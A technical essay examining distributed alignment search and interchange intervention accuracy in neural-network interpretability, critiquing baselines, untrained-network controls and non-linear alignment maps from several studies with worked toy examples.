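For the answer letter, a perfect score in the best layer is not evidence of a separate variable, because the counterfactual label is the source's answer and copying the whole vector late enough in the network is bound to produce it. In the best layer, DAS did no better than copying the whole vector, and for Gemma-2 it did slightly worse (97% against 100% on the colour questions). The mean over layers is more informative, because copying the whole vector succeeds in fewer layers.

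The answer position is a better test. Some pairs change the position of the right choice, some change the letters, and some change both. An untouched run passes only when the letters alone change, and copying the source's answer passes only when the position alone changes. Neither strategy passes when both change, which is why DAS leads by 12 to 23 points in the best layer.

The city results look weaker when compared with no intervention than with zero. Mueller and colleagues dropped examples that the model got wrong, so leaving the model untouched passes every pair that asks about a different attribute. Those pairs are half the total, so the score without intervening is at least 50%. For a city's country, DAS scored 64% in its best layer, at most 14 points higher. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the whole-vector baseline fails completely on these attributes, and its best scores, between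 53% and 62%, are indeed about what one would get without intervening.

Neither benchmark has a random-subspace row in its main table of results for these methods. The omission matters most for large intervention sizes, and in RAVEL the best size for DAS was often 512 or 2,048 coordinates out of 4,096. A random subspace of 2,048 coordinates would carry half the squared distance between the two runs. Huang and colleagues found that larger sizes generally changed the chosen attribute more often and preserved the others less often. Random directions would probably produce some of the same pattern, so part of it may not depend on what the search found.

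Mueller and colleagues did include a random control in the other half of their benchmark, which tests methods for finding the network components that matter for a task. On a measure where zero is ideal, random selections of connections, averaged over three draws, scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the language models. The best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.18, so readers can see how far they are from chance.

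A random row would be more useful now that the searches are more powerful. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that locate variables with non-linear functions. The whole-vector baseline stays the same however flexible the search is, so a wider margin over it could come from a better description of the network or from the extra freedom to fit one.

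### The ceiling

When an input is paired with itself, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on these pairs equals task accuracy, provided that the high-level model solves the task. This sets a loose upper limit on the overall score. With n inputs, self-swaps make up 1/n of all pairs, so a network with accuracy p can reach an IIA of at most 1 − (1 − p)/n. For four inputs and one error, the limit is 93.75%. For a thousand inputs and an accuracy of 50%, it is 99.95%.

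Task accuracy is still a natural reference point. If a swap puts the layer in a state that an ordinary input would have produced, the later layers should make mistakes as often as usual. Alpaca's results are consistent with this: its best IIA is 0.86 and its task accuracy is 0.85. When researchers drop the inputs that a network gets wrong, as Mueller and colleagues do, the reference point rises to about 1.

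But a swap can also leave the layer in a state that no input produces, and then IIA can far exceed task accuracy. For example, a network might have two hidden units. The first is +1 when the correct answer is "true" and −1 when it is "false", but it has no connection to the output. The second is always 0.1, and the network answers "true" whenever this unit is above zero. The network therefore always answers "true" and is right half the time on a balanced task.

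Now suppose the hypothesis is that the hidden layer holds the correct answer, so the counterfactual label is the correct answer for the source. Swapping along the diagonal direction, which weights both units equally, adds half the difference between the two runs' first units to the second unit. The second unit becomes

$$0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c_{\text{source}} - c_{\text{base}})$$

where c is the value of the first unit. If the base's correct answer is "true" and the source's is "false", the second unit falls to −0.9 and the network answers "false", as predicted. If the two are the other way round, it rises to 1.1 and the network answers "true", again as predicted. If both are "true", nothing changes and the swap passes. It fails only when both are "false".

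IIA is 75%, compared with 50% for the untouched run, the whole-layer swap and a constant answer. On label-changing pairs, IIA is 100%. The map is an ordinary rotation, and the network never uses the information that the swap relies on. The diagonal direction connects a unit that encodes the right answer to a unit that controls the output, so a search that maximises IIA is likely to pick it.

Sutter and colleagues report scores above task accuracy in real language models. They tested a 410-million-parameter Pythia model throughout its training on ordinary text, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Scores from linear maps tracked the model's own accuracy more closely than scores from non-linear maps did, but sometimes exceeded it. Sutter and colleagues infer that even a linear map may "learn the task". Running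 the same search in an untrained network can detect this, but the four floors cannot, because none involves fitting.

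## Untrained networks under a linear search

An untrained network contains no learned variable for DAS to find, so any score above the floor comes from the search and the information that the random weights happen to carry from input to output. Geiger and colleagues ran this control when they introduced DAS. They froze networks with random weights, which get hierarchical equality right 50% of the time, and fit DAS's orthogonal matrix. They kept the input at 16 dimensions (four objects of four numbers each) and increased the size of the hidden layers, expecting larger layers to contain more random structure for DAS to exploit.

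DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Shengwei Ming, who later ran similar tests on BERT, reports an IIA of 0.64 for a hidden layer 256 times the input dimension (4,096 units for 16 input dimensions) in the blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026).

Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This describes the small networks well, but it holds for the large ones only if "entirely new behaviors" means reliable ones. An untrained network has no ability at hierarchical equality, yet the swaps made a large one follow the equality algorithm noticeably more often than chance, with an accuracy of 0.64. In the caption to the same result, they attribute the rise to DAS searching "a large space of random mechanisms", which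 fits the evidence better.

The control supports the paper's main result. The trained networks had 16 or 32 units per layer, and the two-equalities model reached 0.99 to 1.00 in their first layer. Untrained networks of about that size stay near 0.50, so the margin is about 50 percentage points. In the second layer, the same model reached at most 0.67. That is well above the score for a small untrained network, but it would mean little in a layer of 4,096 units, where random weights give 0.64. An untrained control therefore needs the same width as the trained network.

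Memorisation could also account for some of the 0.64. An orthogonal matrix for 4,096 units has about 8.4 million free parameters, and Geiger and colleagues fitted their matrices for trained networks on 640,000 examples. If the 0.64 was measured on the same pairs used to fit the matrix, as the scores in their main results were, it may overstate how well the swaps work on new pairs.

### Why width raises the score

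A random layer with enough units usually keeps different inputs distinct, so it carries the information needed to compute any high-level variable, though not in a convenient form. This does not explain how an orthogonal matrix can make a frozen, random output respond to that information.

The simplest case is a swap in the last hidden layer, where only a weighted sum separates the activations from the answer. Let w be the vector of output weights, so that the network answers "true" when w·h plus a constant is above zero. Let Δ be the source activations minus the base activations. Swapping along one direction a, of unit length, changes the output by

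$$(w\cdot a)\,(a\cdot \Delta)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the direction affects the output, and the second how far apart the two inputs lie along it. A useful direction needs both. The largest increase that any direction can produce is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + w\cdot\Delta\big)$$

and the direction that produces it lies halfway between w and Δ.

Replacing the whole layer changes the output by w·Δ. In an untrained network, w and Δ are unrelated, and unrelated vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so w·Δ is typically about 1/√d of the product of their lengths. Replacing only the component along the best single direction can therefore move the output about √d/2 times as far as replacing the whole layer. That ratio is about 2 for 16 units and about 32 for 4,096. The diagonal direction in the two-unit network at the end of the previous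 section worked the same way.

DAS cannot choose a new direction for each pair, though. One direction has to work for all of them, and the output after a swap is

$$O_{\text{swap}} = O_{\text{base}} + G(\text{source}) - G(\text{base}), \qquad G(x) = (w\cdot a)\,(a\cdot h(x))$$

G is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and the search succeeds to the extent that some G tracks the high-level variable. Wider layers help here too. No weighted sum of the raw inputs can show whether two random vectors are equal, because equality depends on the size of their difference, not its sign. Each ReLU unit (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs) adds one bend to the functions G can represent. Sixteen units provide too few bends to detect equality in general, but thousands can approximate it roughly.

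*Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps* studies the closely related question of when a random layer of threshold units lets a linear classifier fit a given set of inputs perfectly. Hierarchical equality is harder than that if the test uses new random vectors, because G then has to work on objects outside DAS's training data. A language task with a limited vocabulary is closer to fitting a fixed set of inputs.

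In this last-layer case, a larger intervention size doesn't help, because any change a subspace makes to a single weighted sum can also be made by one direction inside it. In earlier layers the calculation is only approximate, since non-linear layers follow the swap. But wide random ReLU layers respond almost linearly to small changes, so the gradient of the output can replace w.

Experiments on trained language models confirm that DAS picks convenient directions of this kind. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports tests on models with added hidden pathways that let a swap change the answer without using the model's natural mechanism. In four models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a gender task ran mainly through those pathways. When DAS could not use the genuine causal subspace, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the examples.

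The result on a second task, SVA, was closer to what happens in a random network. With the genuine subspace excluded, DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples in the two Pythia models, but only 20% to 51% of those successes relied mainly on the added pathways. The rest must have used a route that nobody had planted.

### What limits the score

Many untrained networks give the same answer to every input because their output varies across inputs by much less than its distance from the decision threshold. DAS can still raise the score in such a network, but only up to a limit. For example, if the unedited output is −1 for all four inputs in the two-bit tasks from the previous section, the network always answers "false". After a swap, the output is −1 + G(source) − G(base), so the answer changes to "true" only if G(source) exceeds G(base) by more than 1.

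Suppose the search finds a direction where G is 1.5 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), 0.75 for (0, 0), and 0 for (0, 1). Only two of the sixteen pairs now give "true". Both have (0, 1) as the base, and their sources are (1, 0) and (1, 1). "True" is the correct counterfactual label for both pairs, whether the task is equality or conjunction.

| Task | Always "false", no swap | After the best linear swap |
|---|---|---|
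| Equality | 8 of 16 (50%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Conjunction | 12 of 16 (75%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |

No other choice of G does better on either task. Swapping an input with itself never changes the answer, and a G that changes more of the right pairs to "true" also changes some of the wrong ones to "true". The 62.5% is close to the 0.64 from the DAS experiment, but this may be a coincidence, since those networks had different inputs and the swap may not have been in the last layer.

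The conjunction score is more of a practical concern because many readers would take 87.5% as good evidence for a hypothesis. A network that gives the same answer to every input can reach that score if it has a layer wide enough to contain the right direction.

Equality tasks also have an accuracy ceiling in the last hidden layer, even if the network's answers vary. The output there is the sum of a term that depends on the base and a term that depends on the source. With two bases, one whose second pair of objects matches and one whose second pair doesn't, and two sources, one whose first pair matches and one whose first pair doesn't, there are four combinations. Under the hypothesis, the output should be positive when both of these pairs match or neither does, and negative when only one matches. But the two outputs that should be positive have the same total as the two that should be negative,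 so at least one of the four must be wrong.

If each equality holds for half the inputs, IIA for swapping one of them cannot exceed 0.75 in that layer, regardless of the layer's width or how well the network is trained. The trained networks of Geiger and colleagues scored between 0.49 and 0.53 there. Their first layer could reach 1.00 because later layers combined the two equalities non-linearly. This limit does not apply to conjunction, which a network can compute by checking whether a sum passes a threshold.

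### BERT with random weights

Geiger and colleagues tested untrained networks only on hierarchical equality. Ming tested an untrained BERT on MoNLI, but this is one person's experiment, published as a blog post.

Ming first repeated the original result, using the high-level model with one variable for negation and one for the relation between the words. After further training on 10,000 MoNLI examples, BERT solved the task almost perfectly. DAS then searched layer 9 with an intervention size of 256. Three runs gave 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952, against 1.00 in the original study. For the control, Ming replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, drawn from the distribution that BERT's designers used to initialise it, and ran DAS again:

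| Network | Size 64 | Size 128 | Size 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT, best of three runs | not tested | not tested | 0.952 |
| BERT with random weights | 0.360 | 0.385 | 0.393 |

Ming describes the random scores as well below the chance level of 0.50 and concludes that DAS cannot find a meaningful alignment in random structure. The gap is large enough to support that conclusion for this set-up. But scores so far below chance need an explanation, because a search that learned nothing should score near 0.50 when the two labels are equally common.

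If IIA here were ordinary accuracy, 0.36 would be far below chance, since chance variation is about one percentage point on a test set of 1,920 pairs, the size used in the original study. Reversing every answer would give 0.64. It is hard to see why gradient descent, which was used to raise the score, would reliably push it below chance.

The metric is a likelier explanation. The post reports task performance as an F1 score, which combines precision (how often a given answer is right when the network outputs it) and recall (how often the network outputs that answer when it should). A macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean of the scores for the two answers. Suppose the labels are balanced and the network always outputs "entailment". The F1 for "entailment" is 2/3, because precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, and the F1 for "neutral" is 0. The macro-averaged F1 is therefore 0.333, although accuracy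 is 0.50.

The task score in Ming's next test falls to exactly 0.333 and stays there, which is what a constant answer would produce. If the IIA figures are also macro-averaged F1 scores, the random BERT is giving the same answer almost every time. Scores of 0.360 to 0.393 would fit a network with 50% accuracy that gives its rarer answer on about 3% to 8% of pairs, regardless of the correct label.

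Two other scores support the same conclusion. If 48.8% of the test labels were of one kind and 51.2% of the other, a network that always gave the same answer would have a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.328 or 0.339, depending on the answer. Both values appear among the IIA scores for heavily randomised networks. When Ming shuffled the labels instead of the weights, the trained BERT scored 0.507, which is about what a network that guesses but still uses both answers would score on either metric.

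This is an inference from the published numbers, and there is at least one other possible cause. Ming started from a version of BERT trained on a dataset with three labels, and a leftover third output would be wrong every time a swap produced it. If the published scores are F1, the conclusion still holds but the gap is smaller, because the comparison in accuracy would be roughly 0.95 against 0.50 rather than 0.39.

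Even then, the choice of location made a low score likely, so the result is not a general estimate of how DAS performs on untrained transformers. Both studies searched only the vector at BERT's classification token, which starts out the same for every sentence. Information about the words reaches it only through attention, which lets one token's vector draw on the others. With small random weights, attention roughly averages over all the tokens. Two sentence pairs that differ in a few words therefore produce almost the same vector at the classification token, so Δ is small and no direction can change the output much.

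The vectors at the changed words carry the identity of the word even in an untrained network, because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. A search on these vectors would be a harder test and closer to the many studies of language models that swap activations at a particular word.

### Randomising from the top down

Ming's second test uses a procedure from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier. Ming randomised the trained BERT's final classifier, then the top layer as well, and continued downwards until no trained weights were left. The swap is in layer 9, with BERT's layers numbered from 0 to 11.

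| Randomised so far | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| and layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| and layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| and layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| and layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| and layers 6 to 0, one at a time | 0.333 | 0.328 to 0.416 |
| and the word embeddings | 0.333 | 0.339 |

Ming counts this as a pass because IIA falls as the trained weights disappear. Ming also calls the decline monotonic, but the score rises at several steps, including two in a row from 0.328 to 0.364 to 0.416. Some of this is noise, since the fully random BERT in the last row scores 0.339, while the one in the earlier test scored 0.393 at size 256. One random network is therefore not enough to set a precise baseline.

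The rows for layers 11 and 10 are the most informative. With the classifier and both of these layers random, BERT no longer solves the task and its F1 matches that of a constant answer, yet IIA is still 0.699. If that score is accuracy, it is 20 points above a constant answer. If it is macro-averaged F1 on balanced labels, accuracy must be at least as high, so the gap is at least as large.

Nothing above the swap had learned to use negation or word relations at that point, but layer 9 still received everything the trained layers below had computed. Assuming DAS fitted a new matrix at each step, it found directions along which the trained information in layer 9 could control a random output. The same mechanism operates in the wide untrained networks, but here the high-level variables are already present in a convenient form, so the search depends much less on chance.

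An IIA of 0.70 in this network is thus evidence that information about the variables is present at the chosen place, but not that the trained network uses it as the hypothesis says, since the layers that would use it were random. The intact BERT scored 0.952, about 25 points higher, and that difference is better evidence for learned use than the distance of 0.952 from 0.50.

In the first randomised row, where only the classifier is random, IIA falls only from 0.952 to 0.947. Ming infers that the causal structure is in the representations and not in the final readout. But task F1 has dropped to 0.760, so the swaps now produce the predicted answer far more reliably than the network produces the right one. The search may have compensated for the random classifier by finding directions with a stronger effect on its output. Testing a matrix fitted on the intact network, unchanged, with the random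 classifier would show how much refitting contributed to the IIA.

The decline in the lower layers is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' results for their trained BERT. The same two-variable hypothesis scored at most 0.67 in layer 7 and up to 1.00 in layer 9, which suggests that much of the relevant information reaches the classification token between those layers. Randomising layers 9 and 8 would prevent that. IIA has fallen to 0.350, about the level of a fully random network, once layer 7 is also random.

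### Early checkpoints

Copies of a model saved early in training, called checkpoints, are a less drastic control than an untrained network. In their Pythia experiment on naming a recipient, Sutter and colleagues found that the alignment map needed for perfect IIA became simpler as training progressed, so an untrained model needs a more complex map than a trained one.

Scores under a linear search roughly tracked the model's own accuracy, though they sometimes exceeded it. On this task, the scores therefore seem to depend substantially, but not wholly, on what the model has learned.

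A fully random network, a network with random upper layers and an early checkpoint answer different questions, because each removes something different from the trained network:

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | What a high IIA would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, width and the freedom of the search | Everything learned | The search and random mixing are enough to produce the score |
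| Layers above the swap random | Learned information at the chosen place | Learned use of that information | The information is present, and a random route can carry it to the output |
| Layers below the swap random | Learned use by the later layers | Learned information at the chosen place | The search can drive the trained output without a learned variable |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network has learned so far | Later learning | The variable appeared early, or the search supplies part of the task |

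Ming's procedure always starts randomizing at the top, so it never tests random lower layers beneath trained upper ones. That test would be useful because a fully random network may score low merely because its output hardly changes. A trained output usually responds strongly to its inputs, so the search could do better with one.

Researchers can check for an unresponsive output by reporting how often the untrained network gives each answer, before and after the swaps. If it almost always gives the same one, a low IIA is weak evidence of what the search could do in a more responsive network. They can also shuffle the trained weights within each matrix instead of drawing new ones. This destroys what the network has learned but keeps the sizes of the weights, which training may have changed considerably.

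An early checkpoint avoids much of this problem, since even brief training usually makes the output vary with the input, but its score is harder to interpret. A model that cannot yet name the right person may already have a variable for the recipient but lack the later steps that turn it into an answer. A high IIA could therefore reflect real structure that the model cannot yet use, or the search itself could be fitting the task. Running the same search on a fully random network of the same design helps to distinguish these cases. If the random network scores as high as the checkpoint, the checkpoint's score is no evidence that the variable has formed.

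## Untrained networks under a non-linear search

An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect a layer's activations, which keeps the scores of small untrained networks close to the floor. A non-linear alignment map can also bend and stretch the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map is flexible enough and a few further assumptions hold, any algorithm can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the same task. They also fit non-linear maps to language models with random weights and reach an IIA of about 100%.

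The proof shows only that such maps exist, not that gradient descent will find them or that a map found on some inputs will work on others. The experiments test both points, and the results differ from task to task.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 concerns the strict version of the claim, in which every swap has to succeed. The swapped-in values must come from runs on real inputs, as in an interchange intervention, and the alignment map may be any invertible function of a layer's activations. The theorem says that a map with an IIA of 100% exists, even for swaps of several variables at once, if five conditions hold:

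1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of vectors of arbitrary real numbers.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer contains enough information to identify the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it, without a tie.
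4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own coordinate, in an order that matches the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability one, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Small ReLU networks can violate it, because ReLU units turn all negative values into zero. But when Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their trained equality network, and repeated this ten times, no two inputs in a run gave the same activations.

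The third condition can fail in theory for a language model whose vocabulary is very large compared with its last layer, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that real models can produce practically all of their tokens.

### A map that looks up the answer

A small example shows how the proof works. The task is to decide whether two bits are equal, and the layer under study has two units. The first unit is 1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ, and the network outputs "true" when this unit is positive. The second unit doesn't affect the output and only distinguishes between inputs that produce the same output. The activations are (1, 1) for input (0, 0), (1, 2) for input (1, 1), (−1, 1) for input (0, 1) and (−1, 2) for input (1, 0).

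This network has already computed the answer by the time it reaches the layer. A perfect alignment map nevertheless exists for the false hypothesis that the layer still holds the first bit as a separate variable and that later layers compare it with the second bit.

To build it, we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and give each input's activations two new coordinates, both equal to the input's number. The first coordinate stands for the first bit, which it determines because it identifies the whole input. The second coordinate is the spare one.

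If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), their coordinates are (2, 2) and (3, 3), and swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 2). No input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any activations not yet in use. The combination also identifies both inputs. The source's first bit is 1 and the base's second bit is 1, so the counterfactual label is "true", and the map can return (1, 3), which makes the network output "true".

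| Source, with base (0, 1) | Coordinates after the swap | Counterfactual label | Activations the map returns | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | false | (−1, 3) | false |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | false | (−1, 1), unchanged | false |
| (1, 0) | (3, 2) | true | (1, 3) | true |
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | true | (1, 4) | true |

The other three bases work the same way, with new activations for each of their nine mixed combinations. All sixteen swaps succeed, although the hypothesis is false. The map already contains the result of every swap, so the network only reads the sign of its first unit.

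The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, starting from the input. In each layer that holds a variable, Sutter and colleagues choose coordinates that each identify the input on their own. The spare coordinates record the earlier variables, so the map can always determine which answer the algorithm would give. It must then use a new setting of the activations that produces this answer. There are always enough unused settings because the inputs and their swaps are countable, while any setting that produces an answer without a tie has uncountably many settings close to it that produce the same answer.

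Such a map is an extreme case of overfitting, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. For one variable and n inputs, it needs a separate entry for each of the n² − n mixed combinations (12 for four inputs, 999,000 for a thousand). Building it also requires knowing exactly how the network responds to activations that never occur normally.

### What changes if the network is untrained

The theorem does not cover untrained networks because its fifth condition excludes them. The condition is there because a self-swap gives back the original activations, so no alignment map can correct a wrong answer from the network (second row of the table).

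But self-swaps are the only swaps with this restriction. An untrained network might answer "false" to all four inputs, but keep their activations distinct and answer "true" for some other activations. A look-up map then passes all twelve mixed combinations and two of the four self-swaps, or 14 of 16 (87.5%). The best linear swap in such a network scored 62.5%. With a thousand inputs, self-swaps are a tiny share of the combinations, and the look-up map could score above 99.9%.

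An untrained network would still fail the strict theory's requirements, because they include giving the right answer when nothing is swapped. IIA leaves out that requirement, except for the few self-swaps. A high IIA is therefore a warning sign when the network's task accuracy is at chance. This warning sign is absent in trained networks that solve the task, which are the networks the theorem covers.

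### An older version of the problem

Philosophers met a similar difficulty when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace the difficulty to early proposals that a system implements a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's states. Critics argued that if any mapping is allowed, almost any system implements almost any computation. These "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that the definition needed stricter criteria.

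The same essay contains an example that needs no look-up table. One circuit computes whether the first pair of inputs is equal and whether the second pair is equal, then compares the two results. Another circuit computes the first equality, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. The second circuit has no component for the second equality, but that equality is true exactly when the first equality and the final answer agree. An invertible recoding of two stored bits therefore turns one circuit into the other, and every intervention on the recoded variables has the predicted effect.

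Whether the second circuit contains the missing variable depends on which recodings are allowed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where each variable is represented. To show that, a researcher has to assign each variable a separate part of the network, and an unrestricted alignment map lets the researcher choose those parts.

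### A trainable non-linear map

Gradient descent cannot search over all invertible functions, so Sutter and colleagues use a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and computes

$$y_1 = h_1 + F(h_2), \qquad y_2 = h_2 + G(y_1)$$

F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the input exactly:

$$h_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad h_1 = y_1 - F(h_2)$$

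F and G can be arbitrarily complex because no step requires inverting them. Sutter and colleagues vary the map's complexity by changing the number of RevNet layers and the hidden size, which is the width of the small networks inside each layer.

A two-unit example shows how such a map raises the score. Suppose the first unit is always 0.1 and the network answers "true" when that unit is positive, so it always answers "true". The second unit holds the difference between two numbers, and the hypothesis is that the layer represents whether they are equal. Let F(h₂) be −|h₂| and let G be zero.

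If the base's numbers are equal, its activations are (0.1, 0). If the source's numbers differ by 2, its value of y₁ is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9. Swapping y₁ and converting back sets the base's first unit to −1.9, and the network outputs "false", as the hypothesis predicts. A difference of −2 gives the same result. A rotation would move the first unit in opposite directions for 2 and −2, so it could produce the right output for at most one of them.

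In this example, F rather than the network compares the two numbers, and the swap carries the result to the unit that controls the output. A linear search must get this kind of non-linearity from thousands of random ReLU units, while a RevNet supplies its own. The one-layer map in the example still fails when both pairs of numbers differ and the source's difference is no larger than the base's. More layers can correct such cases, because they let the effect of a swap depend on the rest of the base's activations.

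### Hierarchical equality

Sutter and colleagues first reproduced the decline in linear scores from the first layer to the third for the two equality hypotheses, in trained networks with 16 units per layer. When they searched with a ten-layer RevNet of hidden size 16, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, including the last hidden layer, where a linear map that swaps one equality cannot exceed 0.75. The non-linear search therefore lost the partial information that a linear search gives about where the network holds a variable.

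They then searched the first layer of networks with random weights, using the hypothesis with both equalities and assigning 8 of the 16 coordinates to each. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, whereas linear maps stay near 50% in untrained networks of this size. Later layers of the untrained networks were even easier to align. One likely reason is that less of the random network lies between the swap and the output.

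The map probably learned to compare objects. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because the 10,000 test swaps used newly drawn random objects. The first layer, as Sutter and colleagues define it, is a linear function of the 16 input numbers, so even with random weights it almost certainly preserves all the information about the four objects. Equality is the same rule for every pair of objects, so a map that learns it from some pairs can apply it to others.

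For a third hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object, IIA instead stayed around 50% in trained networks with every kind of map, although the construction in the proof suggests that a perfect map should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues scored the map on the swaps used to fit it. The RevNet scored over 0.99 with 1,000 training swaps but never above 0.55 with 1,280,000. It could memorize the small set, but it had too little capacity to memorize the large one and did not learn a general rule that covered it.

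The trained network also makes this variable hard to read. In the third layer, the closest two inputs with different values for the equalities were about 0.015 apart, and the closest two with the same values were about 0.0003 apart. The ratio was about 45, compared with about 2 for the raw inputs. Training had pushed together inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the equalities. The object's identity was still present, but in differences so small that they would be hard for a RevNet to use.

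Earlier in training, the network aligned somewhat with the same hypothesized algorithm, mostly in the third layer, but it lost this alignment by the end of training.

### Indirect object identification

The Pythia experiments use indirect object identification, a task in which the model must name the recipient. A typical input is "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues compare only the first tokens of the two names, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

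Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In the order ABAB, the first person named is the giver and the answer is the second person, and in ABBA these roles are reversed. The example has the order ABBA, so swapping in the variable from "Tom and Ana found a coin. Tom gave it to", which has the order ABAB, should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". The source supplies only the order, and both possible answers come from the base.

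Sutter and colleagues searched the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the layer's coordinates. Only the two larger models learn the task during training, but all four reached an IIA of nearly 100% with random weights under a non-linear map.

The two small models scored lower after full training than before it, so subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would give a negative result. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, when their activations come to point in similar directions, which makes the relevant information harder to extract with the map. If so, a low score after training may reflect the geometry of the activations rather than the absence of a variable.

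### The complexity a map needs

Sutter and colleagues also fitted maps of different depths to checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model from throughout its training. The model begins to solve the task at about step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Untrained model | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| RevNet, eight layers | near-perfect | near-perfect throughout |
| RevNet, four layers | near-perfect | drops around step 1,000, then recovers |
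| RevNet, one or two layers | not yet perfect | eventually perfect |
| Linear | not yet perfect | roughly follows the model's own accuracy and ends close to perfect |

The eight-layer map gives the same result before and after the model learns the task, so its score contains almost no information about learning. The simpler maps' scores do change. As training progresses, the model computes more of the task itself, leaving less for the map to compute.

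The drop at step 1,000 may occur because the model then relies mainly on how common each word is. If it mostly ignores the context, the order of the names is harder to extract from its activations. This would also explain why an untrained model can be easier to align than a slightly trained one, since random weights mix the input without favouring any part of it.

These maps were hard to train, which makes failed searches difficult to interpret. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 steps would probably have concluded that the network could not be aligned. The whole run, two million training swaps in batches of 256, takes only about 7,800 steps. The two smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a different learning rate.

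Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment on five more training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. One of these models solved the task, but even a non-linear map could not be aligned with it. They attribute this mainly to poor training of the map, whose settings they had not tuned extensively. The same kind of map can therefore reach 100% on an untrained model and fail on a trained model that solves the task.

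### Names the map has not seen

In the main experiment, the training and test sets use the same names but share no sentences. Sutter and colleagues also tested the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the two sets. In the untrained model, the non-linear map now had low IIA on the test set. In the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map scored reasonably high.

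Ordinary held-out sentences did not reveal the problem because, even when the object and place were new, the names and their order had already appeared in training. Suppose the data contains 100 names. They form 9,900 ordered pairs, or 19,800 combinations with two possible orders for the sentence. In a million training swaps, each combination would appear as the base about fifty times.

The map can therefore learn separately, for each name, how to make a random network produce it. In an untrained Pythia model, the input vector for "Juana" is unrelated to the vector that makes "Juana" a likely output, because both are random. The connection between them can't be inferred from swaps that involve other names. A trained model has learned a general way to predict a name that appears in the context, and a map that uses this mechanism can also work for new names.

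The main paper's discussion mentions only that the map fails to generalise, and the trained model's success is reported in an appendix. Together, the two results are much less damaging to IIA than the headline figure of 100%, because a non-linear search did distinguish a trained model from an untrained one when memorising names was not enough to pass the test.

The experiment covers only one model size, and the paper does not report how well the map fitted the training names in the untrained model. If it fitted them poorly too, the result would show that the search failed, not that the map failed to generalise. The caption also gives K = 1 for the map without defining K. If K is the number of RevNet layers, the map was much simpler than the eight-layer one that was near-perfect in the untrained model. Repeating the test with eight layers and reporting both training and test scores would distinguish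 a failed search from a failure to generalise.

### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma over which maps to allow. If they allow only linear maps, they assume that the network stores its variables linearly and may miss any it stores in another way. If they allow any map, every algorithm fits, so the test is uninformative. There is no established rule for how complex a map may be between these extremes.

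The problem is clearest in networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three equalities, P, Q and R, whose answer is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", or equivalently "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm stores the two conjunctions, "P and Q" and "Q and R", and a second stores Q and the disjunction "P or R". They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to hold the second algorithm's variables there, and tested both algorithms on both networks.

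| Network trained to store | Linear map, matching algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | nearly perfect |
| Q, "P or R" | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | perfect |

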